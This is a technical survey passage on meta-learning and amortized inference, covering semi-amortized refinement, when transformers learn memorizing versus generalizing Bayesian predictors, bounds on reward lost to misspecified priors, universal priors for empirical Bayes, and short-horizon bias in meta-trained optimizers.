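A natural remedy is to refine the encoder's answer with further gradient steps for each input, which is how *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) describes semi-amortized methods. In the experiments of Cremer and colleagues, these steps could gain at most the amortization gap, which was 1.34 nats per image for digits and 37.47 for colour photographs.

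*ELPAC* (2026) applies the idea to a model that infers each patient's stage and subtype. Extra optimization steps on a patient's own data improved the estimated stage at every budget tested, up to 50 steps. The estimated subtypes stayed stable, so the extra computation helped only with the stage estimates.

Refinement also needs the information that the first answer lacked. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) considers networks that first compress the data into a summary. One kind of refinement keeps the summary and improves the inference from it, and the other changes the summary. In the coin example, if the summary is the frequency of heads, the first kind can only return 0.79 in both cases, so recovering 2/3 and 11/12 requires going back to the tosses.

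*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses how much to refine each answer. The system accepts the network's answer if a summary of the dataset is close enough to the summaries of the training datasets. Otherwise it draws samples from the network's answer and weights each one by its exact posterior probability (up to a constant) divided by the probability the network gave it. If a few samples carry too much of the weight, the system switches to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

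| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at once | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after MCMC | Total minutes | Estimated minutes with MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 659 | 11,594 |

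The totals include training the network. A few datasets in three of the problems failed every check. In the human decisions problem, MCMC ran on fewer than 5% of the datasets but took about 80% of the time. Starting MCMC from the network's rejected answers still shortened its warm-up there.

The first check measures how unusual a dataset is, and an unusual dataset can still get a good answer. By design, the check rejects about 5% of datasets drawn from the training distribution. In the problem with yes-or-no outcomes, all 10,000 test datasets came from that distribution, and the check rejected 481. Their answers already appeared to be good, so the extra computation gained little. Li and colleagues also warn that a dataset close to the training data may still get a poor answer.

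### How much computation does each case deserve?

A system that can refine its answer has to choose how much refinement to do. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, interprets reasoning language models as such systems, where training supplies an amortized answer and reasoning at test time is a search that improves on it. The thresholds of Li and colleagues determine the amount of refinement by fixed rules, without estimating the value of computation.

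In the coin predictor example, the one-toss case is nine times as common as the ten-toss case. If the computation needed for an exact answer is counted as a loss of 0.01 nats, the exact calculation is worthwhile in the ten-toss case, where it reduces prediction loss by 0.149 nats, but not in the one-toss case, where it reduces it by 0.0014. Using it only in the ten-toss case gives an average net gain of about 0.014 nats per case.

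The predictor cannot follow this policy because it receives the same input in both cases. It can only refine every answer or none, and refining every answer gives a net gain of about 0.006. To use computation well, a network therefore needs some indication of how wrong its first answer is likely to be, and getting that indication may itself take computation.

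## Do learned policies carry over to tasks unlike those they were trained on?

A trained policy carries over to new tasks only to the extent that the prior implied by its training covers them. In the two-arm example, an agent trained on unknown arms with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 learns to try the unknown arm first when it has two pulls. If it is then tested only on arms with rates between 0 and 0.5, it averages about 0.75, although pulling the known arm twice would give 1.10, while on arms with rates between 0.5 and 1 it averages 1.47, close to the best possible 1.50. The agent uses the same policy in both tests, and it is still Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

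A second problem is that the training tasks are usually only a sample from the distribution the designer has in mind. As with the network trained on only a hundred coins, the predictor with the lowest training loss is the best one for the sample, but it may not be the best one for the wider distribution.

### Few training tasks and many

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which of the two predictors a transformer learns. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each example has eight input numbers and an output, which is the sum of the inputs weighted by the coefficients, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer reads a sequence of up to 16 examples from one task and predicts each output from its inputs and the examples before it. The researchers drew M tasks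 from a Gaussian distribution and trained only on those, with new inputs and noise in every sequence.

The exact Bayesian answer is known for both priors. If only the M training tasks are possible, the best estimate of the coefficients is an average of the training tasks' coefficients w⁽ⁱ⁾, weighted by how well each explains the examples (x_j, y_j) seen so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

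If any coefficients from the Gaussian are possible, the best estimate is ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares while pulling the coefficients towards zero:

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Suppose the training tasks have a single coefficient, either 1 or −1, and a new task has the coefficient 0.5. After one example with input 1 and output 0.5, the first formula gives 0.96 and ridge regression gives 0.40. After ten such examples, the first formula gives almost exactly 1 and ridge regression gives 0.49. With more examples, the first formula puts more probability on the wrong coefficient, because its prior gives 0.5 no probability at all.

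With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the Bayesian predictor for its training set, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. It then did much better than the corresponding Bayesian predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, so it had not fully minimized its training loss.

Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the network more sequences from each one. The extra data moved its predictions on the training tasks towards the first formula when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. They call this boundary a task-diversity threshold.

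Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider embeddings raised it. This fits the idea that the threshold depends partly on how much the network can store. With 32,768 tasks, the first formula needs a table of 262,144 coefficients, while ridge regression needs no such table. A threshold measured on one network is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a larger one needs.

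Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network departs from the optimal predictor for its training distribution. Ridge regression is also Bayes-optimal, but its prior is the Gaussian that the training tasks came from. It is still unclear why training would favour ridge regression, which has the higher training loss.

### Weighing fit against complexity

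Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer that the general rule is simpler. They define two Bayesian predictors, a memorizing one for the training tasks and a generalizing one for the distribution those tasks were drawn from. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem. In the first, a task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The second is the regression problem above. In the third, a task is an item with a yes-or-no label. The network sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, then labels another noisy copy of one of them.

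In all three, the networks mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. Adding tasks moved them from memorizing to generalizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved them back to memorizing, so a network that handled new tasks well partway through training later lost that ability. This is known as transient generalization.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight s on the memorizing one and 1 − s on the generalizing one. The weight depends on the number of training steps N:

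$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K is each predictor's complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the researchers ran several compression programs on each predictor's code and data and took the smallest result.

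The formula treats training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. The second term of η is the prior, which favours short programs. The first is the evidence, which grows more slowly than the number of training steps because networks improve less per step as training goes on. The network generalizes early in training, when the prior dominates, and memorizes once the evidence outweighs it.

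The switch happens when η = 0, at

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex, which raises the numerator, and brings the two predictors' answers closer together, which lowers ΔL. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time to the switch. Experiments on the urn problem confirmed that this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two measured points deviated from the predicted curve.

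| Problem | Agreement between the formula's predictions and the network's | Correlation between s and how close the network is to the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figures in the middle column are averages over many combinations of network width, input length and task size. They depend on three free parameters, α, β and γ, which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the network's own outputs, so they aren't predictions from first principles. They fitted only these three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the formula also worked for numbers of tasks and training steps left out of the fit, so it is more than curve-fitting. But anyone with a new network would have to measure part of its behaviour before the formula could predict the rest. The last column adds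 little, because it measures closeness to the memorizing predictor from the same kind of output.

The formula also covers only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave its extension to new tasks for later work, though the choice between the two predictors matters most on new tasks.

The two groups disagree about the effect of long training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training brings a network closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that on the urn problem, a network trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorizing. They interpret the threshold as the point where this drift becomes too slow to notice in a normal training run. If the two predictors give almost the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may never happen in practice.

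They also change what "Bayesian" means here, arguing that a network can be Bayes-optimal given a preference for simple solutions even when it doesn't minimize its training loss. But with a suitable preference, many departures from the optimum could count as Bayes-optimal. The standard is therefore informative only if researchers choose the preference in advance, and here they had to fit part of it.

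### How much reward a wrong prior loses

For an agent, the natural measure is the reward it loses by acting on the wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound this loss for Thompson sampling. Let P be the real task distribution, P′ the agent's prior, and ε the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the arms' average rewards lie between 0 and 1, then over H pulls the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

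$$2H^2\varepsilon.$$

The wrong prior changes the agent's choices a little at each pull, and these changes add up to a probability of at most 2Hε that the whole run turns out differently. Such a run can lose at most H, so the expected loss is at most 2H²ε. With ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.2 over 10 pulls and 20 over 100. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, so no general bound for Thompson sampling can grow more slowly with H.

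This result does not cover every algorithm that uses a prior. For example, if an agent always pulls a certain arm when its prior gives that arm any chance of being the best, a tiny change in the prior can change its behaviour completely.

An agent that is exactly Bayes-optimal for P′ has a tighter limit on its loss under P, at most 2Hε compared with the best policy for P. Any fixed policy earns between 0 and H, so replacing P with P′ changes its expected total by at most Hε. Let π be the best policy for P and π′ the best for P′. Under P′, π earns at most Hε less than it does under P, and π′ earns at least as much as π. Under P, π′ earns at most Hε less than it does under P′, and therefore at most 2Hε less than π. For ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.02 over 10 pulls and 0.2 over 100.

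Neither limit helps when the training set is finite and the real distribution is continuous. A set of a hundred training coins has probability 1 under the training distribution and 0 under the real one, so ε = 1 and both limits exceed the most the agent could earn. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) addresses this case. Its agent receives N tasks drawn from an unknown prior, and its regret is measured on that prior. The paper estimates the density of tasks from the sample. The estimated density gives some probability to tasks between the sampled ones, so it can overlap with the true distribution, which a distribution over only the sampled tasks cannot do.

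Simchowitz and colleagues study a simple version of this estimation problem, in which arms give a reward of 0 or 1 and their success rates come from a standard family of distributions. The number of training tasks sufficient for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². If the horizon doubles, ε has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep their bound the same, which takes 16 times as many tasks.

Reward also depends on what the agent estimates from earlier tasks. In one of their simulations, six arms were split into two groups of three, and arms in the same group tended to be good or bad together. An agent that learned only each arm's average levelled off at a much lower reward than one that also learned these correlations. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the second agent's reward was competitive with that of an agent given the correct prior.

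### Acting outside the training range

In Kuo and colleagues' Tiger experiment, the hints were right 70% of the time in training and 80% in testing. The agent that had learned by prediction performed better in testing than the one trained on reward alone, but the scores don't show how much either agent lost by training with hints of a different accuracy.

That loss is easy to calculate for a simpler version in which the tiger stays put and the agent can listen any number of times before opening one door. The best rule is to listen until one door is ahead by four hints if the hints are 70% accurate, or by three if they are 80% accurate.

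| Agent's rule | Average with 70% hints | Average with 80% hints |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lead of three | −4.43 | 3.46 |
| Wait for a lead of four | −2.94 | 2.96 |

An agent trained on weak hints loses 0.50 when the hints improve, because it listens too long, while one trained on strong hints loses 1.50 when they get worse, because it opens the tiger's door too often. So two policies tested equally far from their training conditions can lose very different amounts.

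Neither agent can correct itself, because the accuracy of the hints never varied in training. Training on a range of accuracies would make accuracy part of the hidden task, and the agent could then estimate it from how often the hints agree. The ambiguity-sensitive agents of Grau-Moya and colleagues instead learned a general caution towards unfamiliar options.

### Priors that cover every test

In some problems, training on a wider range of tasks can prepare a network for any test distribution. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Universal priors* for a problem called empirical Bayes. For example, an insurer might have last year's claim counts for n drivers and want to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. This would be a simple Bayesian calculation if the insurer knew how the rates were distributed among drivers, but it doesn't.

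A transformer can read all n counts and return all n estimates. For each training dataset, the program creates a new distribution of rates by choosing a few rates at random and giving them random weights. It then draws a rate for each of n drivers from that distribution and generates their counts.

Cannella and colleagues compare the ideal result of this training with an estimator that knows the true distribution of rates. For every distribution of rates up to a known maximum, the extra squared error is at most a constant times

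$$\frac{\log^3 n}{n(\log\log n)^2}.$$

This is within a factor of about log n of the best that any method can guarantee.

The proof works because the random training distributions fall close enough to every possible test distribution with more than negligible probability. The posterior then concentrates near the true distribution as counts accumulate. Cannella and colleagues measure closeness by the counts two distributions would produce, not by their rates. This avoids the problem with finite task sets above, because two distributions with no rates in common can still produce nearly the same counts.

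Ridge regression is robust for a similar reason. Its Gaussian prior makes a coefficient of 5 extremely unlikely but not impossible, so evidence can overcome the prior. If a new task has that coefficient, one noiseless example with input 1 gives an estimate of 4.0, and ten give 4.9. A predictor that had memorized training tasks with coefficients 1 and −1 would stay at 1 however many examples it saw.

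A broad prior can worsen predictions on short inputs. Spreading probability evenly over 1,024 tasks instead of 32 raises the bound on a mixture's excess log loss from 5 bits to 10. The theorem also assumes that the transformer reproduces the ideal estimator. For a network trained on a limited number of datasets, the number of datasets that Cannella and colleagues can prove sufficient grows faster than any power of n.

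### Inputs longer than those in training

A network may also get more evidence about familiar tasks than it did in training. Cannella and colleagues study transformers that receive no information about the order of their inputs and let each input attend to all the others. In their model of such a network, the estimate for a driver depends only on that driver's count and on the proportions of the different counts in the whole dataset, so duplicating the dataset leaves each driver's estimate unchanged.

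An exact Bayesian would become more certain with twice as much data. The network instead behaves as though it still had the n observations it trained on, spread over the larger dataset. In Bayesian terms, it uses a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1:

$$\text{posterior}\;\propto\;\text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,n/n_{\text{test}}}.$$

For example, suppose a coin predictor of this kind was trained on ten tosses and is now given 40, of which 30 are heads. With a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads on the next toss is 31/42, or 0.738. The tempered version counts the tosses as 7.5 heads and 2.5 tails and gives 8.5/12, or 0.708. After 4,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the exact answer is close to 0.75, but the tempered one is still 0.708.

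Training length also limits accuracy in the drivers problem. The error bound shrinks at first as the test dataset grows, then levels off at roughly 1/n, where n is the dataset length used in training. In experiments, the regret of transformers trained on datasets of 512 counts continued to fall on longer inputs, though the improvement tended to level off.

Cannella and colleagues tested the tempering directly by training transformers to choose between two distributions, a task for which they could compute the exact answer. They then compared the models' outputs on longer inputs with posteriors tempered by many powers. The match was closest when the power was about n/n_test, as predicted.

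Language models and the agents in bandit experiments use the order of their inputs, so this derivation doesn't apply to them. An agent that samples from a tempered posterior would stay uncertain and explore for too long, whereas some of the language models that Chen and colleagues trained on 50 pulls permanently stopped choosing the best arm in runs of 300 pulls.

### Telling the intended prior from the training set

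Good performance on new tasks does not show which prior a network has learned, because different priors can give identical predictions on short inputs. Suppose a network is trained on only two coins, with chances of heads of 0.211 and 0.789. The averages of these chances, their squares and their cubes are the same as for coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the optimal predictors for the two sets of coins agree on the first three tosses. After three heads, the two-coin predictor gives the next head a probability of 0.778, compared with 0.800 for the other. After ten heads, the probabilities are 0.789 and 0.917.

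A useful test therefore needs inputs on which the two predictors disagree, usually long inputs or unusual tasks. It should also compare the network with both predictors on the training tasks. A network that has learned the intended prior does worse on those tasks than the memorizing predictor, so a training loss close to the theoretical minimum is a warning sign. Another test is to train longer on the same tasks, which moved the networks of Raventós and colleagues in opposite directions depending on which side of the threshold they were on.

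Comparing average predictions can also be misleading. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two unknown coefficients and one observation, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with one that makes it likely that some coefficients are exactly zero. Under both priors, the average estimate of each coefficient is 0.5, so the average prediction for new inputs of 1 and −1 is 0. However, the Gaussian prior makes outputs near 0 the most likely, while the other prior gives two separate peaks, one on either side of 0. The squared difference between average predictions, which Raventós and colleagues used, is zero here even though the predicted distributions differ.

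Aswadi and colleagues' predictive Monte Carlo method compares the implied beliefs instead. From an empty prompt, the two-coin network should produce sequences whose long-run frequencies of heads cluster around 0.21 and 0.79, while a network with the intended prior should produce frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also applied the method at several points in training. In regression with 32 tasks, the sampled beliefs moved towards the generalizing posterior first and the memorizing posterior later, so transient generalization appears in the implied beliefs as well as in the predictions.

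A network may also use different methods for different parts of one task, so that one part carries over and another doesn't. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on sequences that switch between several moving systems, each marked by a label that changes from one sequence to the next. When an earlier system resumes, the network has to use that system's label to predict the first position, but for the second it can work out from the first which system has returned.

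The networks learned the second kind of prediction much earlier in training than the first. When the researchers pruned the networks to find the connections behind each kind, they found completely separate circuits. Checkpoints of OLMo, a language model, showed a similar gap between the first and second words of a translation task. A single average score on unfamiliar sequences would mix the two abilities, so researchers have to test them separately.

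## Why do optimizers trained on short runs become short-sighted, and can it be fixed?

Meta-learning can also produce a rule for training other networks. An optimizer changes a network's weights at each training step, usually by moving them against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far they move. People design most optimizers by hand, but a learned optimizer is a small neural network that takes the gradient and a few running averages for each weight and outputs the change to make.

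In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains another network on a task. In the outer loop, meta-training adjusts the optimizer to improve a meta-objective, such as the loss after a given number of inner steps or the average loss over those steps. The same method can tune a learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size changes during training.

Meta-training takes thousands of outer updates, and each needs at least part of an inner run. If every update used a full-length run, meta-training would take as much computation as thousands of ordinary training runs. Backpropagating through a long run also requires storing its intermediate states, and the gradient can explode or vanish. Researchers therefore cut the inner run short. Optimizers trained this way tend to lower the loss quickly and then stall, much as a bandit agent trained on single pulls never tries the unknown arm.

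### Two ways of cutting a run short

Suppose we want an optimizer for runs of 10,000 steps, but the outer loop can handle only 100 steps at a time. We could score the optimizer on 100-step runs, but this objective is biased, because even a perfect outer loop would find the best optimizer for 100 steps rather than 10,000.

The other option is to keep the full run and divide it into 100 windows. The outer loop computes a gradient in each window, treating the network's state at the start of the window as fixed. The score covers all 10,000 steps, but the gradient is biased because it ignores how the optimizer's steps in one window affect later windows.

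A better gradient estimator can correct the second error but not the first. Both errors tend to make the step size too small, and a simple example shows why.

### A bowl with one steep side and one flat side

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem called the noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl, and the curvature h determines how steeply it rises in each direction. At every step, the optimizer receives the gradient of a bowl with the same shape but a randomly shifted minimum. The shift c has mean 0 and variance s², and represents the randomness of training on small batches of data.

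If θ is the distance from the true minimum in one direction, a step of size a changes it to θ − ah(θ − c), or (1 − ah)θ + ahc. Let A be the mean squared distance. The shift is independent of θ and averages zero, so the cross term disappears and

$$A'=(1-ah)^2A+a^2h^2s^2.$$

The first term shrinks the old distance, and the second adds noise in proportion to the square of the step size. The excess loss, or the loss above its minimum, is ½Σhᵢ Aᵢ over all directions.

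A greedy schedule picks the step size that makes the next loss as low as possible. Setting the derivative of the next excess loss to zero gives

$$a=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+s^2)}.$$

With a single direction, the greedy learning rate is a = A/(h(A + s²)), and after each step 1/A′ = 1/A + 1/s². A smaller A now always leads to a smaller A later, so the greedy schedule also gives the best final loss. Wu and colleagues prove this for a single direction, and the result also holds for bowls that are equally steep and equally noisy in all directions.

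The result fails when two different directions have to share a single step size. In this example, the curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the noise variance is 1 in both directions, and A starts at 1 and 100, so each direction contributes half of the initial excess loss of 1. The table shows the excess loss under three schedules, calculated by iterating the formula for A′.

| Schedule | After 10 steps | After 300 steps | After 600 steps |
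|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Fixed step size of 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| Step size 1 for 300 steps, then 1/2, 1/3, and so on | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

The greedy schedule starts with a step size of about 0.5. Once it has made most of its progress in the steep direction, much of the remaining loss there comes from noise, which a smaller step reduces immediately. The step size falls to about 0.09 after 10 steps and 0.015 after 600. At that size, the distance in the flat direction shrinks by only about 0.015% per step, and almost all of the final loss of 0.38 comes from that direction.

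Steps of size 1 make no progress in the steep direction, because each one replaces the old distance with fresh noise, but they reduce A in the flat direction from 100 to 0.25. Smaller steps then average out the noise in the steep direction. The first smaller step cuts the excess loss from 0.50 to 0.25.

A meta-objective that scored these three schedules after 10 steps would select the greedy one. Scoring them after 300 steps would still rank the schedule that ends with the lowest loss last. The fixed step size of 0.24 is about the best constant choice for 600 steps, but its final excess loss is still about 35 times that of the best schedule in the table.

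Wu and colleagues found the same ranking on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 for the greedy schedule, 42.19 for the best fixed learning rate and momentum (the fraction of each step carried into the next), and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the final loss. The optimized schedule kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before reducing it.

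Without noise, the greedy choice of learning rate and momentum did as well as the optimized schedule. Short-horizon bias in this model therefore requires both noise and unequal curvature, and neural network training usually has both.

### When the gradient points the wrong way

The same bowl illustrates the second error. A fixed step size of 0.1 for 600 steps gives a final excess loss of 0.177, and 0.11 gives 0.163, so the outer loop should raise the step size.

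Now suppose the outer loop uses one-step windows and treats A at the start of each window as fixed. The gradients from the first 15 windows favour a larger step, but those from later windows favour a smaller one, and so does the sum over all windows. A larger step adds noise in the steep direction within the same window, while most of its benefit in the flat direction appears in later windows, which each window's gradient leaves out.

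*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports the same reversal in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. The outer loop tuned the learning rate of Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, starting near the best value. With very short windows, it reduced the learning rate and the loss rose. The sum of the windows' gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so the outer loop tended to move in the wrong direction.

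### What happens in neural networks

Wu and colleagues also tested short horizons on real networks. They tuned only the learning rate and momentum, and gave the outer loop far more computation than is practical, so that any failure would come from the meta-objective and not from optimizing it poorly.

In the first experiment, a network with two layers of 100 units learned to classify handwritten digits. The learning rate followed a decay formula with an adjustable starting value and decay exponent. Wu and colleagues optimized both for the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best exponent for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best exponent for 20,000, so the learning rate tuned for 100 steps fell much faster.

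They then ran all the schedules for 20,000 steps. The training loss with the 100-step schedule was over a thousand times the loss with the 20,000-step schedule. Differences in classification error were smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

The second experiment adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, on the digits and on small colour photographs. From widely different starting values, the learning rate quickly became very small and progress slowed. Wu and colleagues then removed the noise from the lookahead by using the same batch of data for all five steps. The learning rate instead became very large and training became unstable, because the lookahead no longer included the noise that makes large steps harmful.

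A weak outer loop can hide this short-sightedness. In some early tests, the learning rate got stuck at values that happened to work well. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on this, because improving the outer loop would then make the optimizer worse.

### Does a longer horizon always help?

The direct remedy is to score the full run and differentiate through all of it. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tried this on small networks, tuning the learning rate, momentum and weight decay from many random starting values. The table compares exact differentiation through 5 steps and through a longer window. Brackets show how many times the outer loop updated the settings.

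| Data and length of run | Test loss, 5-step window | Longer window | Test loss, longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, 200 steps | 30 (20) | 200 steps | 14 (30) |
| Kin8nm, 200 steps | 0.052 (20) | 200 steps | 0.032 (30) |
| Power, 200 steps | 100 (20) | 200 steps | 49 (30) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 steps | 0.45 (100) | 1,000 steps | 0.450 (50) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 steps | 0.386 (1,000) | 200 steps | 0.400 (50) |
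| Energy, 4,000 steps | 0.93 (400) | 4,000 steps | 5.2 (30) |

On the small regression problems in the first three rows, the full window cut the average test loss by 38% to 53%. Longer windows brought no improvement on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In the last row, the full window did much worse than the 5-step window, despite using about 30 times as much computation.

One likely reason is the number of outer updates. In the last row, the short window allowed 400 updates during a single training run. The full window needed a new run of 4,000 steps for each update, and Clarke and colleagues made only 30. They expect more updates would help but take an impractical amount of computation. A full horizon removes the bias, but it can leave the outer loop with too few updates to find good settings.

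This explanation is less convincing for the 1,000-step Fashion-MNIST runs, where the full window still had half as many updates. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the loss surface of a more complicated problem has many local optima of similar quality, and that removing the bias doesn't stop the optimizer from getting stuck in one.

Their own method uses implicit differentiation. If training has converged, the gradient of the training loss at the final weights is zero, and differentiating that equation shows how the final weights depend on the settings without replaying the run. This works for weight decay, which moves the minimum. The learning rate generally doesn't move it, so the exact formula gives a gradient of zero for the learning rate, even though it matters a great deal in any run of limited length.

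Clarke and colleagues get a useful gradient by applying the formula to the weight update and keeping only the first five terms of a series. They acknowledge that their method is still locally greedy and may suffer from short-horizon bias. It still did much better than leaving the settings at their random starting values. On the 4,000-step Energy runs, its average loss was 0.96, compared with 24 for untuned settings.

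On the 10,000-step Fashion-MNIST runs, this approximate method had a lower loss (0.369) than the exact 5-step method (0.386). Clarke and colleagues suggest that errors in the approximate gradient may keep the outer loop from moving so directly toward the short-horizon optimum. If they are right, the approximate method benefited from the kind of weak outer loop that Wu and colleagues warn about.

### Removing the cause

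Wu and colleagues point out that a short horizon is harmless if the curvature is equal in every direction or the gradient has no noise. Larger batches of data reduce the noise. A preconditioner, which rescales the gradient in each direction, can make the curvature more equal.

If each direction in the two-direction example gets its own greedy step size, the excess loss after 600 steps is 0.0008. This is lower than for any schedule in the table, because each direction becomes a one-dimensional problem for which the greedy choice is optimal. This is an ideal case, since the program uses the exact curvature of each direction.

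Clarke and colleagues tried something similar by learning a separate learning rate for every weight. This reduced the average loss on Energy from 0.96 to 0.6, but raised it from 0.369 to 0.398 on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.13 to 1.33 on colour photographs. More runs also diverged. Tuning this many settings in the outer loop makes it easier to overfit the validation data.

### Carrying information from one window to the next

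Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without differentiating through the training run. They add a small random change ε to the learned optimizer's weights in one copy and subtract it in another, then train a network with each copy. The difference in loss shows whether the change helped. The basic method has to finish the whole training run before it can update the optimizer.

Persistent evolution strategies allow an update after every window. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe the method and use it with windows of 50 steps. Each pair of copies continues from where it stopped, with a new random change. Its present state depends on all the earlier changes too, so the method multiplies the difference in loss by the sum of all changes so far:

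$$\hat g_k=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\xi_k^{(i)}\,\Delta L_k^{(i)},\qquad \xi_k^{(i)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon^{(i,j)}.$$

Here P is the number of pairs, σ² is the variance of the random changes, and ΔL is the difference in loss between the two copies of a pair over window k. Multiplying by the accumulated sum accounts for the effect of earlier steps on later windows, so the estimate is unbiased for a slightly smoothed version of the meta-objective. Multiplying by only the latest ε would bring back the biased gradient. The variance of the sum grows with each window, which tends to make estimates noisier late in the run.

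This corrects the gradient but not the objective. If the inner runs in meta-training last at most 2,000 steps, an accurate gradient leads to the best optimizer for runs of up to 2,000 steps.

### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

Meta-training can also tune the rules a reinforcement learning agent uses to update its policy, or learn the entire update rule. This adds another source of bias, because each update changes the data the agent collects next. Most methods leave out the sampling correction, a term in the exact gradient that credits early experience for its effect on later policies.

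In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured both sources of bias. They trained agents on bandits while meta-learning two learning rates, one for the early part of each agent's life and one for the late part. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though not with every increase in length. Including the correction also tended to reduce it.

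The unbiased estimator, which used the whole 79-update window and the full correction, had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the estimator that used one-step windows without the correction. This is partly because the one-step gradients are about ten times smaller.

Vuorio and colleagues then used a grid world with two objects whose rewards swap every 6,400 steps. The outer loop trained a small network to set how strongly the agent's training encourages random actions. The window length largely determined which solution the outer loop found. The sampling correction seemed to help with short windows, but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies quickly found a good solution but then drifted away from it.

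Vuorio and colleagues conclude that none of the estimators is good enough to train complex rules on complicated problems. Their tests are small, and they acknowledge that truncated gradients have worked in practice, including for learning whole reinforcement learning algorithms.

Two compromises were proposed in 2021. One mixes several window lengths in a single update. The other, by Flennerhag and colleagues, changes the meta-objective to use a bootstrapped target. The program runs the inner loop for some extra steps and treats the resulting agent as a target. It then adjusts the update rule so that the agent gets closer to the target in fewer steps, without differentiating through the extra ones. This extends the horizon with little extra computation, but only as far as the target. In the two-direction bowl, a target made by running the greedy schedule for a few more steps would still make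 little progress in the flat direction.

### Where learned optimizers stand

VeLO, a learned optimizer from 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to train on long runs. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that its meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for training neural networks), about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. Its inner runs lasted up to 200,000 steps, and its meta-objective was the final loss. VeLO outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. Despite its long inner runs, it failed on models with more than about 600 million weights, which were much larger than those in its training tasks.

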